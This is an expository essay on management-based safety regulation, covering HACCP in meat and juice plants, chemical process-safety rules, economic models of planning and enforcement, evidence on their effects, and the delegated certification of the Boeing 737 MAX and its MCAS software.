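# Management-based regulation in safety-critical industries and where it failed

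## What it means to regulate a firm's management

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls for them and usually carry out the plan, but leaves the choice of controls to the firm. Regulators apply it to food, chemicals, offshore oil and other fields where each site has its own dangers. The more familiar kinds of safety rule are prescriptive rules, which dictate a specific design, technology or action, and performance-based rules, which set a measurable result to reach or avoid.

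American meat plants work under a management-based rule that the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the branch of the US Department of Agriculture that oversees meat and poultry, published in July 1996. It requires each plant to run a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) system. The plant draws a flow chart of its process and identifies what could make the food unsafe at each step, from bacteria to drug residues. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan* requires the plant to address any hazard that a "prudent establishment" would control because it has occurred before or could reasonably occur in that type of product.

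Next the plant chooses its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard or cut it to an acceptable level, such as cooking in an oven. It sets a critical limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how and how often to take readings. When a reading misses the limit, the plant must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a repeat and keep any contaminated product off the market. The plant must record the actual values. A responsible manager signs the plan, and signs again at least once a year after reassessing it.

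The plant sets its own limits, which must at least satisfy any performance standard FSIS has issued. FSIS does not approve the plan in advance, but the plant must show that the plan deserves trust. FSIS's *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (2021) separates two ways of showing this, validation and verification, and a plant can pass either one and fail the other. Validation is evidence that the plan, as designed, can control the hazard. It consists of scientific support for the design, followed by measurements in the plant itself. Verification is the continuing check that the system still runs as intended, through calibration, direct observation and review of records.

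### Planning, acting and output

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the standard account, defines the approach as one that directs firms to plan towards public goals and gives them flexibility in how they reach those goals. It classifies rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls "technology-based", intervene when the firm acts, by specifying equipment or steps. Performance-based rules intervene at the output, by specifying the safety the firm must achieve or the harm it must avoid. Management-based rules intervene earlier, while the firm is planning.

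US meat law has regulated one hazard, *Salmonella* in cooked meat, in all three ways. For fully cooked patties, the rule is a table of temperatures and times. In the version that FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999) reproduces for inspectors, the centre of the patty must reach 151°F (66.1°C) and stay there for 41 seconds, or 152°F for 32 seconds, and so on up to 157°F (69.4°C) or more for 10 seconds. The plant must also measure at least one patty from each production line every hour. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) still required patty makers to use one of the listed procedures.

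FSIS once set similar cooking instructions for roast beef. In January 1999 it replaced them with a required result, a "6.5-log10 reduction" of *Salmonella*, and kept the old instructions as optional guidance. An *x*-log10 reduction means that each bacterium has a probability of 1/10^*x* of surviving. At 6.5 that is about one in 3.2 million, so a joint with ten million bacteria before cooking would have about three afterwards, on average. The plant may choose its own process, provided that it includes some cooking. It may also aim for a different reduction if it can show an equal probability that no live *Salmonella* remains.

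A HACCP plan requires the plant to look for every likely route by which the same bacterium could reach the customer. In its cooking guideline, FSIS (2021) lists undercooking, cross-contamination, ingredients added after the heat treatment, food handlers and animals. A cooking table addresses only undercooking.

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 National Academies study of high-hazard industries, bases a second typology on this difference in scope. It sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one cause of a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). The patty table is a micro-means rule, and the roast beef standard is a micro-ends rule. HACCP is macro-means because it requires analysis and planning aimed at the whole problem of unsafe food. The fourth type, macro-ends, covers general duties and liability, such as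 the duty of American employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

### What a management system contains

Management-based rules usually require a firm to have a safety management system (SMS), its organised routine for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and correcting faults. The usual elements hardly vary between industries. The firm analyses its risks, compares possible controls and adopts the ones it prefers. It writes down its working rules, trains managers and workers in them, keeps records and monitors whether people comply. It then uses periodic audits to revise the plan. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), which covers the environmental version, adds that managers assign responsibility, provide resources and report results to the top of the company.

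Engineers and managers summarise this as a "plan, do, check, act" cycle. In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule for chemical plants that follows the cycle closely. The rule covers process safety, which is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions. OSHA wrote it after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984.

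At the "plan" stage, a firm analyses what could go wrong in each process that involves listed chemicals above a set quantity. It ranks the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and past incidents, and identifies possible controls, from warning devices to training. At the "do" stage, it writes operating procedures for normal running and emergencies and gives them to the workers concerned. At the "check" stage, it certifies the procedures every year and audits compliance every three years. At the "act" stage, it revises the procedures when the process, the technology or the state of knowledge changes, so that they don't go out of date.

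Many firms build a safety management system (SMS) without any law requiring it. This becomes regulation when an outside body with legal power requires the system and can punish firms that don't have one.

### The choices a regulator has to make

Management-based rules can differ so much that judging one is little help in judging another. The largest difference is whether the firm has to carry out its plan. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they use them, plan reductions and report on the planning to the state, but it does not require them to carry out the plan. HACCP requires firms both to make a plan and to carry it out.

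Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show when planning alone is enough. A firm pays a cost *C* to plan. Planning reveals *M*, the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. Without regulation, the firm plans only if the expected payoff, E(*M*), exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan only if *M* turns out to be positive. Government can add one penalty for not planning and another for planning but not carrying out the plan.

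If planning and the resulting controls both pay for the firm, no mandate is necessary. If the firm expects planning to cost too much but would profit from the results, the state only has to require it to plan, which is the theory behind the Massachusetts law. If planning pays but the resulting controls lose money, the state has to enforce the controls. If neither pays, the state has to enforce both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. They argue that food safety is an example, because investigators find it hard to trace contamination to a particular plant, so the plant has too little reason to plan or to spend money on controls.

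Because controls are what protect people, a regulator might punish only the failure to carry out plans, but in the model this can discourage firms from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, and no gain otherwise. E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a fix that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million, the expected payoff drops to minus $100,000. The firm then does better not to plan, and if it has already planned, it has a reason to hide what it found. An effective duty to implement therefore needs at least some duty to plan openly, and a regulator able to judge both. Firms will write plans that minimise their own costs if the regulator cannot judge the planning, and it cannot expect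 them to carry out the expensive parts if planning is all it can judge.

Regulators also differ in when they see a firm's plan. They can require approval beforehand, keep a copy on file without approving it, or read it during an inspection or after an accident. Canada has required prior approval of HACCP plans for fish processing, while the United States has not. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference largely to money. Early involvement makes most sense where nobody can say in advance what a good plan looks like, or where firms might treat planning as a formality. But it takes staff time, and the regulator still has to inspect later.

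Deciding how much detail to require is harder. The Massachusetts regulations require firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. Inspectors cannot enforce vague criteria consistently, and a firm can more easily win an inspector over and exploit the ambiguity. But detailed criteria remove the flexibility that made the approach attractive. Some agencies compromise by writing a general rule and adding detailed, non-binding guidance, though firms may come to treat the guidance as binding anyway.

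Regulators also choose how secret to keep the plans. Massachusetts treats them as proprietary, so it loses any pressure that neighbours might put on firms if they could read them. HACCP gives government inspectors access to plans and records, which is less open than publishing them.

Finally, someone has to check that firms comply. In the early 2000s, Department of Agriculture inspectors were continuously present in meat plants, while the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors about once a year. A regulator can also let firms hire private auditors. Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan, and the EPA has experimented with outside auditors, including insurers' engineers. Private auditors can specialise, and they help a small public budget go further, but they have a motive to please the firms that pay them, so the regulator has to oversee the auditors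 as well as the firms.

### What it is not

Voluntary self-regulation can involve the same planning as management-based regulation. Around 1990, Congress and the main US chemical trade association both responded to the danger of chemical accidents, Congress with a section of the Clean Air Act and the association with a programme named Responsible Care. Both told firms to identify what could go wrong and write plans to prevent it. The two approaches differ in who imposes the requirements and what happens to firms that refuse. Coglianese and Nash reserve "regulation" for requirements that government imposes. They use "mandate" for those imposed by a private body, such as Ford's requirement that its main suppliers adopt a standard environmental management system. The penalty for refusing a mandate is the loss of a customer or a membership. Government can also encourage good management without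 requiring it, for instance by offering exemptions from routine inspections. A firm that lets a voluntary programme decay has broken no law, so the programme's failure is weak evidence about compulsory rules.

Under delegated certification, the regulator authorises people, often the manufacturer's own employees, to certify on its behalf that a product meets the rules. The firm takes over the checking, but the regulator still writes the standards, which may be as prescriptive as the patty table. In a meat plant, an employee would sign, for FSIS, that the patties had stayed at 157°F for ten seconds. Under HACCP, by contrast, the plant decides where to measure and what number counts as safe. The two arrangements can coexist in one company, and critics of "self-regulation" often mean both.

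Many professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", which the Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) treats as a mislabelling. The two types differ in what counts as a violation. A firm with no plan complies with a performance-based rule if its results are good enough, but violates a management-based rule however good its results are. In that sense management-based rules are themselves prescriptive, as the National Academies point out, since they require firms to manage themselves in a specified way and allow no substitute.

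Disclosure duties are harder to classify, and the classification depends on their purpose. Some labels are meant to inform shoppers. But Coglianese and Lazer consider a duty to collect and report figures an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers notice their own pollution. Most management-based rules go much further and require the firm to base plans and procedures on what it learns.

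In the literature, management-based regulation is also called enforced or mandated self-regulation, reflexive regulation, and process-based or systems-based standards. The National Academies also count safety cases as management-based regulation. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

### Mixed cases

The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management-based rules with others aimed at specific sources of risk. The 1996 HACCP rule is an example. *Elimination of Requirements for Partial Quality Control Programs* (Federal Register, 2000) lists its other requirements: written sanitation procedures, regular testing for *E. coli* in slaughterhouses, and performance standards for *Salmonella*.

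When FSIS proposed performance standards for cooked meat, several industry commenters objected that letting each plant set its own safety objectives would fit HACCP better. FSIS refused, replying that performance standards define how effective plants' plans have to be and give the agency a way to hold plants accountable. It said of the plans and the standards that "neither is sufficient by itself". In 2001, however, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's legal authority, partly because they measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

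The best-known failures occurred under regimes that were at least as mixed. Aircraft certification in the United States relied on design and performance standards, and the regulator delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Offshore drilling had detailed equipment rules, but its management rule, Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS), became compulsory only through a regulation issued in October 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Bank capital rules required a minimum cushion against losses but let some banks calculate its size with their own statistical models.

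| Regime | Prescriptive part | Performance-based part | Management-based part | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification, when the regulator approved the 737 MAX | Specific design requirements | Required results, such as emptying a full cabin within 90 seconds | No duty on manufacturers to run a full SMS | The regulator and, under the ODA, the manufacturer's own employees |
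| US offshore drilling before October 2010 | Detailed rules on equipment and its testing | Liability for oil spills, a macro-ends rule | A voluntary industry programme | Government inspectors |
| Bank capital rules that allow internal models | Fixed formulas for banks without an approved model | A minimum ratio of capital to measured risk | Standards for how a bank builds, tests and oversees its model | Bank supervisors, who approve the model in advance |

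## The argument for regulating management, and its measured effects

If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, a regulator would have no need of management-based rules. It could write an endlessly detailed prescriptive rule, or tax every harm at exactly its cost to society, and do just as well. Coglianese and Lazer start from this observation. Real agencies have to ration their effort, so the best type of rule is the one that achieves the goal at the lowest total cost to agencies and firms. The case for regulating management then has four premises:

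1. The regulator cannot cheaply measure the harm, so it cannot enforce a performance-based rule.
2. Firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescriptive rule to suit them all.
3. Firms know their own risks, and the ways to control them, better than the regulator does.
4. The regulator can make firms act on that knowledge.

### Harm that is hard to measure, firms that are hard to compare

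Meat inspection shows why measuring harm can be difficult. Inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive, and contamination varies so much within a batch that a single sample can miss it. No such test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and the accidents it is meant to prevent are already improbable.

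A regulator can often measure a stand-in for the harm it wants to prevent, but the stand-in is useful only if it is closely tied to that harm. A regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without a detector on the chimney. The EPA limits the mercury that power plants emit per unit of energy, and the link from mercury to illness is well understood. In their 2018 study of high-hazard industries, the National Academies warn of a "streetlight effect", in which agencies regulate whatever is easiest to measure. They also cite child-resistant packaging, where a manufacturer can pass the test with a package that many adults cannot open either.

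An agency that cannot measure a harm also cannot measure whether its management-based rule reduces it, a difficulty that is less often noticed. The National Academies accept this, writing that such rules rest on the assumption that consistent attention to an organisation's risks will make catastrophes less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically".

The premise that regulated facilities vary widely is easier to document. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, OSHA's process safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug factories to wastewater plants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even among juice makers, no two used the same raw materials, the same technique or identical buildings.

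Still, firms that differ in most ways can share their most important hazard, and a uniform rule then has a large practical advantage. US offshore inspectors make more than 20,000 inspections a year. They use a standard checklist and often visit several facilities in a day, a pace they could not keep if every facility had its own rules. A regulator can also let an unusual firm substitute an equally safe method, though it then needs staff who can judge the substitutes. Coglianese and Lazer's test applies to each part of a problem separately, so one industry can reasonably have a prescriptive rule for one hazard and a management-based rule for the rest.

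### What firms know

A plant's own staff know how a particular step can go wrong and how a change would affect the cost and speed of the line. They also notice sudden changes in the plant long before an inspector could. But the firm may not have worked out its risks, since the expected gain may not cover the cost of looking. The premise is better read as a claim that the firm could do this analysis most cheaply, and the law has to require it because the firm might not otherwise do it.

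Even this weaker claim is open to doubt for catastrophes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are a normal feature of complex technologies. Small failures happen all the time, and safety devices and skilled operators cope with them. Occasionally two or more combine and defeat the safeguards. If the parts of the system are tightly connected, the trouble then spreads faster than anyone can respond, or in a form the operators cannot understand. A firm may know far more than the regulator and still not know enough to prevent or control such an accident.

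Firms also vary in competence, and smaller ones in particular may struggle to interpret a management-based rule. The National Academies cite Chinander and colleagues (1998), who studied risk management plans for hazardous chemicals and found that some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to get below the threshold at which the rule applied. Some of that storage was unsafe, so the rule had increased the danger.

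### Whether the regulator can make firms act

Coglianese and Lazer do not assume that this last premise holds. They call the benefits of giving firms flexibility "just potential", because the regulator still has to get firms to include public goals in their plans and then carry out those plans. They add that the conditions that make other kinds of rule ineffective may also make it harder for government to specify good management. The premise is therefore most doubtful in the situations that call for a management-based rule.

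Their model of planning and implementation roughly indicates how much enforcement the premise requires. As before, *C* is the cost of planning and *M* is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. Let *P*₁ be the expected penalty for not planning, and *P*₂ the expected penalty for planning but not implementing. A firm that ignores the rule loses *P*₁. A firm that plans but doesn't implement loses *C* + *P*₂. A firm that does both has a net payoff of *M* − *C*.

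The firm's choices are easiest to work out backwards. Once it has planned, it will carry out the plan if *M* is greater than −*P*₂, in other words if the work costs less than the penalty. Before planning it does not know *M*, so it weighs the average of what it might find. It will plan if

E[max(*M*, −*P*₂)] − *C* > −*P*₁.

The firm in the earlier example sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a $1 million saving and a 10% chance that it will uncover a $2 million repair that benefits only the public. To get the repair done, the regulator needs a *P*₂ above $2 million. But enforcing the repair lowers the expected payoff from planning to minus $100,000, as before. If planning also costs $50,000, the payoff falls to minus $150,000, so the firm will plan only if *P*₁ is more than $150,000.

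Both penalties are averages, equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one in five firms that skip the analysis, the fine for skipping it has to exceed $750,000. If they catch one in ten firms that leave the repair undone, the fine for not making the repair has to exceed $20 million.

Now suppose *P*₂ is only $500,000. A firm that discovers the $2 million problem will accept the penalty and leave the hazard in place. Planning now breaks even, so a token penalty for not planning is enough to make the firm plan. Every firm will submit a plan, but none will make the expensive repairs. This is one cause of paper compliance, in which the documents satisfy the rule but the practice they describe is absent or ineffective.

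A firm can spend even less by leaving the hazard out of the plan. *P*₂ then never applies, because the plan contains nothing to implement for that hazard. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm may well find it easiest to hide the hazards that only its own expertise would reveal. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, punishing falsified data and requiring some independent measurement, but they also insist that the regulator needs staff who can judge whether a plan fits the facts.

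In the early years of HACCP, the US agencies mostly lacked such staff. On their yearly visits to fish processors, FDA inspectors usually examined a single product line. In about half of those visits, the line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it.

The inspectors stationed in meat plants could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of the total. It found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. Officials at the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

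### Measured effects

A rule works if harm falls by more than it would have without the rule. Poor compliance does not prove that a rule has failed, since no type of rule gets perfect compliance. Much of the early evidence cannot show whether rules worked, because it only compares harm before and after they took effect.

After HACCP began, *Salmonella* in raw meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The combined rate of the seven bacterial infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA did not adopt its process safety rule until 1992.

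Massachusetts credits its planning law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87% fall in emissions. In a survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found through planning, although the law did not require them to. But many New England states without a comparable law also cut emissions by more than the national average. Something else in the region, perhaps the decline or modernisation of its factories, could explain much of the Massachusetts result.

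Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, dealt with this problem by using a much larger comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and found that those under the laws made larger cuts in the total pounds of toxic chemicals they released than plants elsewhere, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Citing an earlier presentation of her work, Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the laws cut their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

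This is the best evidence that requiring firms to plan can change what they do. It is stronger than the Massachusetts figures because anything that affected factories across the country would show up in both groups. But it is not an experiment, and states that chose to pass such laws may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways.

The data also have weaknesses. Plants report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on how well regulators can check them. A pound of one chemical can be much more dangerous than a pound of another. Coglianese and Nash note that some firms reduce their use of a chemical just enough to fall below a planning rule's threshold, which may barely change the risk.

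The National Academies, citing Bennear's article and two other studies, say that the effect of management-based regulation on behaviour may be difficult to sustain. A new rule gets managers to think about problems they had ignored. After they have solved the easy ones, they find it harder to stay diligent, and at least some firms come to treat the planning as paperwork.

The clearest result for food concerns juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) analysed CDC records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same years in a group the rule did not cover, to remove trends common to both. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its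 estimated cost.

The FDA had predicted costs of $44 million to $58 million in the first year and $23 million a year after that. Dividing the recurring cost by the number of illnesses prevented gives roughly $45,000 to $50,000 per illness. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because public records miss many cases of food poisoning.

It is unclear whether HACCP deserves the credit. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a market-oriented research centre, argues that the solution for juice was pasteurisation, and that the FDA covered every kind of juice when only apple and orange were causing trouble. Defenders can reply that a management-based rule is meant to let firms choose their own controls, and that many might not have pasteurised without it. But the juice rule also limits that choice by requiring processors to achieve a 5-log10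 reduction in the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice. That requirement is performance-based, and the illness figures cannot separate its effect from that of the planning.

Minor and Parrett (2020), in *An evaluation of the USDA's policy to reduce listeria illnesses*, later applied their method to the Department of Agriculture's rules on *Listeria* in ready-to-eat meat and poultry, again with data from 1998 to 2008. Illnesses fell by about 60 a year because outbreaks became fewer and smaller. But the department's 2001 proposal would have added performance standards to HACCP, so this result too is evidence about a mixture of rules.

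### Real gains, but not a mainstay

Coglianese and Nash compared Bennear's findings with those of three other teams that had studied something weaker than a legal duty. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Those facilities reported more progress than facilities without a system on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks, but no significant advantage on air and water emissions, which government already regulated.

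Jason Scott Johnston examined a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers. Its roughly 300 members had improved considerably since 1992, but much of the improvement came before the programme started in 1998. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied an EPA campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The river got cleaner, and they attributed much of the improvement to the enforcement actions that accompanied the campaign.

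Coglianese and Nash conclude that focusing on management can produce real gains, but that these are "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" for the approach to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Many participants at the workshop behind their paper thought the largest improvements depended on heavy capital investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that a planning requirement would lead firms to either.

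It is also unclear whether formal management systems themselves cause the improvement. Robert Kagan's research on pulp and paper mills in four countries found that firms with committed managers polluted less. If the commitment reduces pollution, and the formal system is merely something that committed managers tend to set up, then forcing a reluctant firm to adopt the system will achieve little. Bennear's result counts against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the plants she studied were required to plan and improved anyway. It does not show that the reluctant firms improved as much as the willing ones.

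Management-based rules may deserve a less harsh judgment in other fields than in environmental policy. Environmental regulators can usually measure what comes out of a chimney or a pipe, and they often know of equipment that would reduce it, so they have strong alternatives to management-based rules. Where regulators can't measure the output and don't know of such equipment, the alternatives may work no better.

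### Rare disasters

Bennear could detect an effect because thousands of plants release chemicals every year. Minor and Parrett had a decade of illnesses and outbreaks to count. Explosions, blowouts and airliner crashes are too rare for such measurements. According to the National Academies, a regulator may therefore believe after a long quiet period that ineffective rules are working, and the public may conclude after a single catastrophe that the rules have failed even though they had been reducing the risk.

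A period without major accidents is weak evidence that a reform has worked. Suppose that an industry has one major accident every 20 years on average, and that accidents occur independently of each other. The probability of going *t* years without one is e^(−*t*/20), or about 61% for a decade. If a reform halved the accident rate, a larger effect than most regulators would promise, the probability of a decade without a major accident would rise only to e^(−10/40), or about 78%.

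Someone who initially thought the reform was equally likely to have halved the accident rate or had no effect should put the probability that it worked at 56% after a decade without an accident, or 36% after a decade with at least one. Neither result justifies much confidence. The industry would have to go about 120 years without an accident for the evidence to favour the reform by 20 to 1, and even if the reform had worked, the chance of such a run is only 5%.

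High-hazard industries are few and differ from each other, which makes the reform's effect hard to detect. Across a hundred similar industries, it would cut the expected number of accidents in a decade from 50 to 25, a difference large enough to detect. Some firms also had management systems long before any law required one, so a new rule could only improve on what they already did. Offshore drilling contractors often work under the management-based rules of several countries at once, which makes the effect of any one country's rule even harder to isolate.

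The economics also differ. A planning law for toxic chemicals can succeed by pointing firms to savings they had overlooked, since wasted chemicals cost money. Preventing a rare explosion mostly means paying every year to avoid something that probably would not have happened that year anyway. In the model, *M* is then usually negative, and the law's success depends on whether the regulator can keep both penalties high. A fading effect is also more dangerous, because a chemical plant can neglect its safety checks for years before anyone is hurt, whereas people may fall ill within weeks if a juice plant gets careless.

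The National Academies suggest that regulators and industry collect data on near misses, which are far more common than disasters. If an industry had ten serious near misses a year and a reform halved the rate, two years of data would be enough to detect the change. The expected count over two years would fall from 20 to 10, and if the rate had not changed, a count of 10 or lower would occur only about 1% of the time. The method works only if near misses have the same causes as disasters and firms report them honestly. The National Academies doubt that the correlation between near misses and disasters is strong enough to support enforceable limits, but think the data could still help regulators see what effect their rules have.

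The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* describes claims about the merits of different types of rule as "too often anecdotal" and finds systematic research lacking, so accident counts cannot settle the argument. This research is equally lacking for prescriptive rules for rare disasters, so the gap is no reason to prefer them. Investigations of particular disasters are more informative because they can establish what the firm had a duty to do, whether it did it, and whether anyone outside the firm was checking.

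## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, until the pilots could no longer control the aircraft.

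The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the design in March 2017 after delegating most of the checking to Boeing employees. US law did not then require aircraft manufacturers to run a safety management system (SMS), so the crashes are mainly evidence about delegated certification. But MCAS went wrong in a part of certification that works much like management-based regulation.

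### How an airliner gets its certificate

Before anyone can operate a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to issue a type certificate for the design. The applicant must show that the design complies with the airworthiness rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by an expert panel that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes, puts the usual time for this process at five to eight years, and the 737 MAX took five.

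The applicant and the FAA first settle which rules apply. A new design must meet the latest rules, but a modified one may keep some older ones. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as an amendment to the 737's original 1967 certificate, so the FAA examined only what Boeing had changed and the areas those changes affected.

Next, the FAA and the applicant agree on certification plans, which set out how the applicant will show compliance in each area, for example by calculation or by flight test. The MAX had 93. The FAA keeps some plans for its own engineers and delegates others. The applicant then runs the tests and writes the reports. Either an FAA engineer or a delegate reviews each report and decides whether the design complies. Once it has all the findings, the FAA issues the certificate.

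The FAA has used delegates for more than 50 years, as have most other aviation authorities. It used to appoint individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorize a whole company. An experienced company can then choose its own delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, whom it paid and supervised even though they acted for the FAA.

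The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated certification work had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of Boeing aircraft. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had not delegated. The staffing figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

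The ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to spare the engineers a stream of questions. Representatives had to try to resolve difficulties within Boeing first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the engineers directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented FAA method of showing compliance, and they then had to submit a summary of the conversation.

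The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything novel or critical to safety. According to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) on the MAX in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The Special Committee counted differently, with 35 of the 93 plans eligible for delegation at the start, and attributed the later increase to the FAA's growing confidence in the design and in Boeing. Delegating more as confidence grows is reasonable if the design stays the same, but Boeing changed MCAS substantially during this period.

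### How a hazard class shapes a design

For complicated systems such as flight controls, the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own analysis. The manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and classifies each failure by its effect. More serious failures must be less likely. The commonly used scale is roughly as follows.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
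|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope reliably; a few people may be killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

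The severity class largely determines how much redundancy the system needs. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. One sensor is enough if the resulting failure is major, but it fails 100 times too often if the failure is hazardous. If the system acts only when two sensors agree, and their faults are independent, the probability that both are wrong in the same hour is (1/100,000)², or one in ten billion, which meets even the limit for catastrophic failures.

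A failure's class also affects how much scrutiny the system gets. Serious failures require numerical analysis and more rigorous software development, and the FAA has more reason to keep the review rather than delegate it. The manufacturer does not have to calculate the probability of a minor failure.

A failure's severity rating depends heavily on how quickly the manufacturer assumes pilots will respond. A failure may be rated only "major" if pilots are expected to counter it within seconds, yet kill everyone on board if they take longer. An optimistic assumption can therefore lower the rating enough to remove the need for a second sensor.

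This is the part of certification that resembles management-based regulation, since the regulator has to judge the firm's own analysis of its hazards.

### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Without a correction, the MAX risked failing the FAA's handling requirements in certain high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

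Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in ordinary flight and hazardous in a rarer, more demanding range of flight conditions. To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, it multiplied the system's probability of failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability it used for the aircraft being in that range at the time. This meant the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet a limit of once in 10 million hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard industry approach, and that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

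Both classes rested on the assumption that pilots would react correctly within four seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to begin the recovery. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the guidance on pilot reaction time. The three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they were expecting the event.

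Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, gives the most detailed account of what happened to this evidence. Boeing engineers included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

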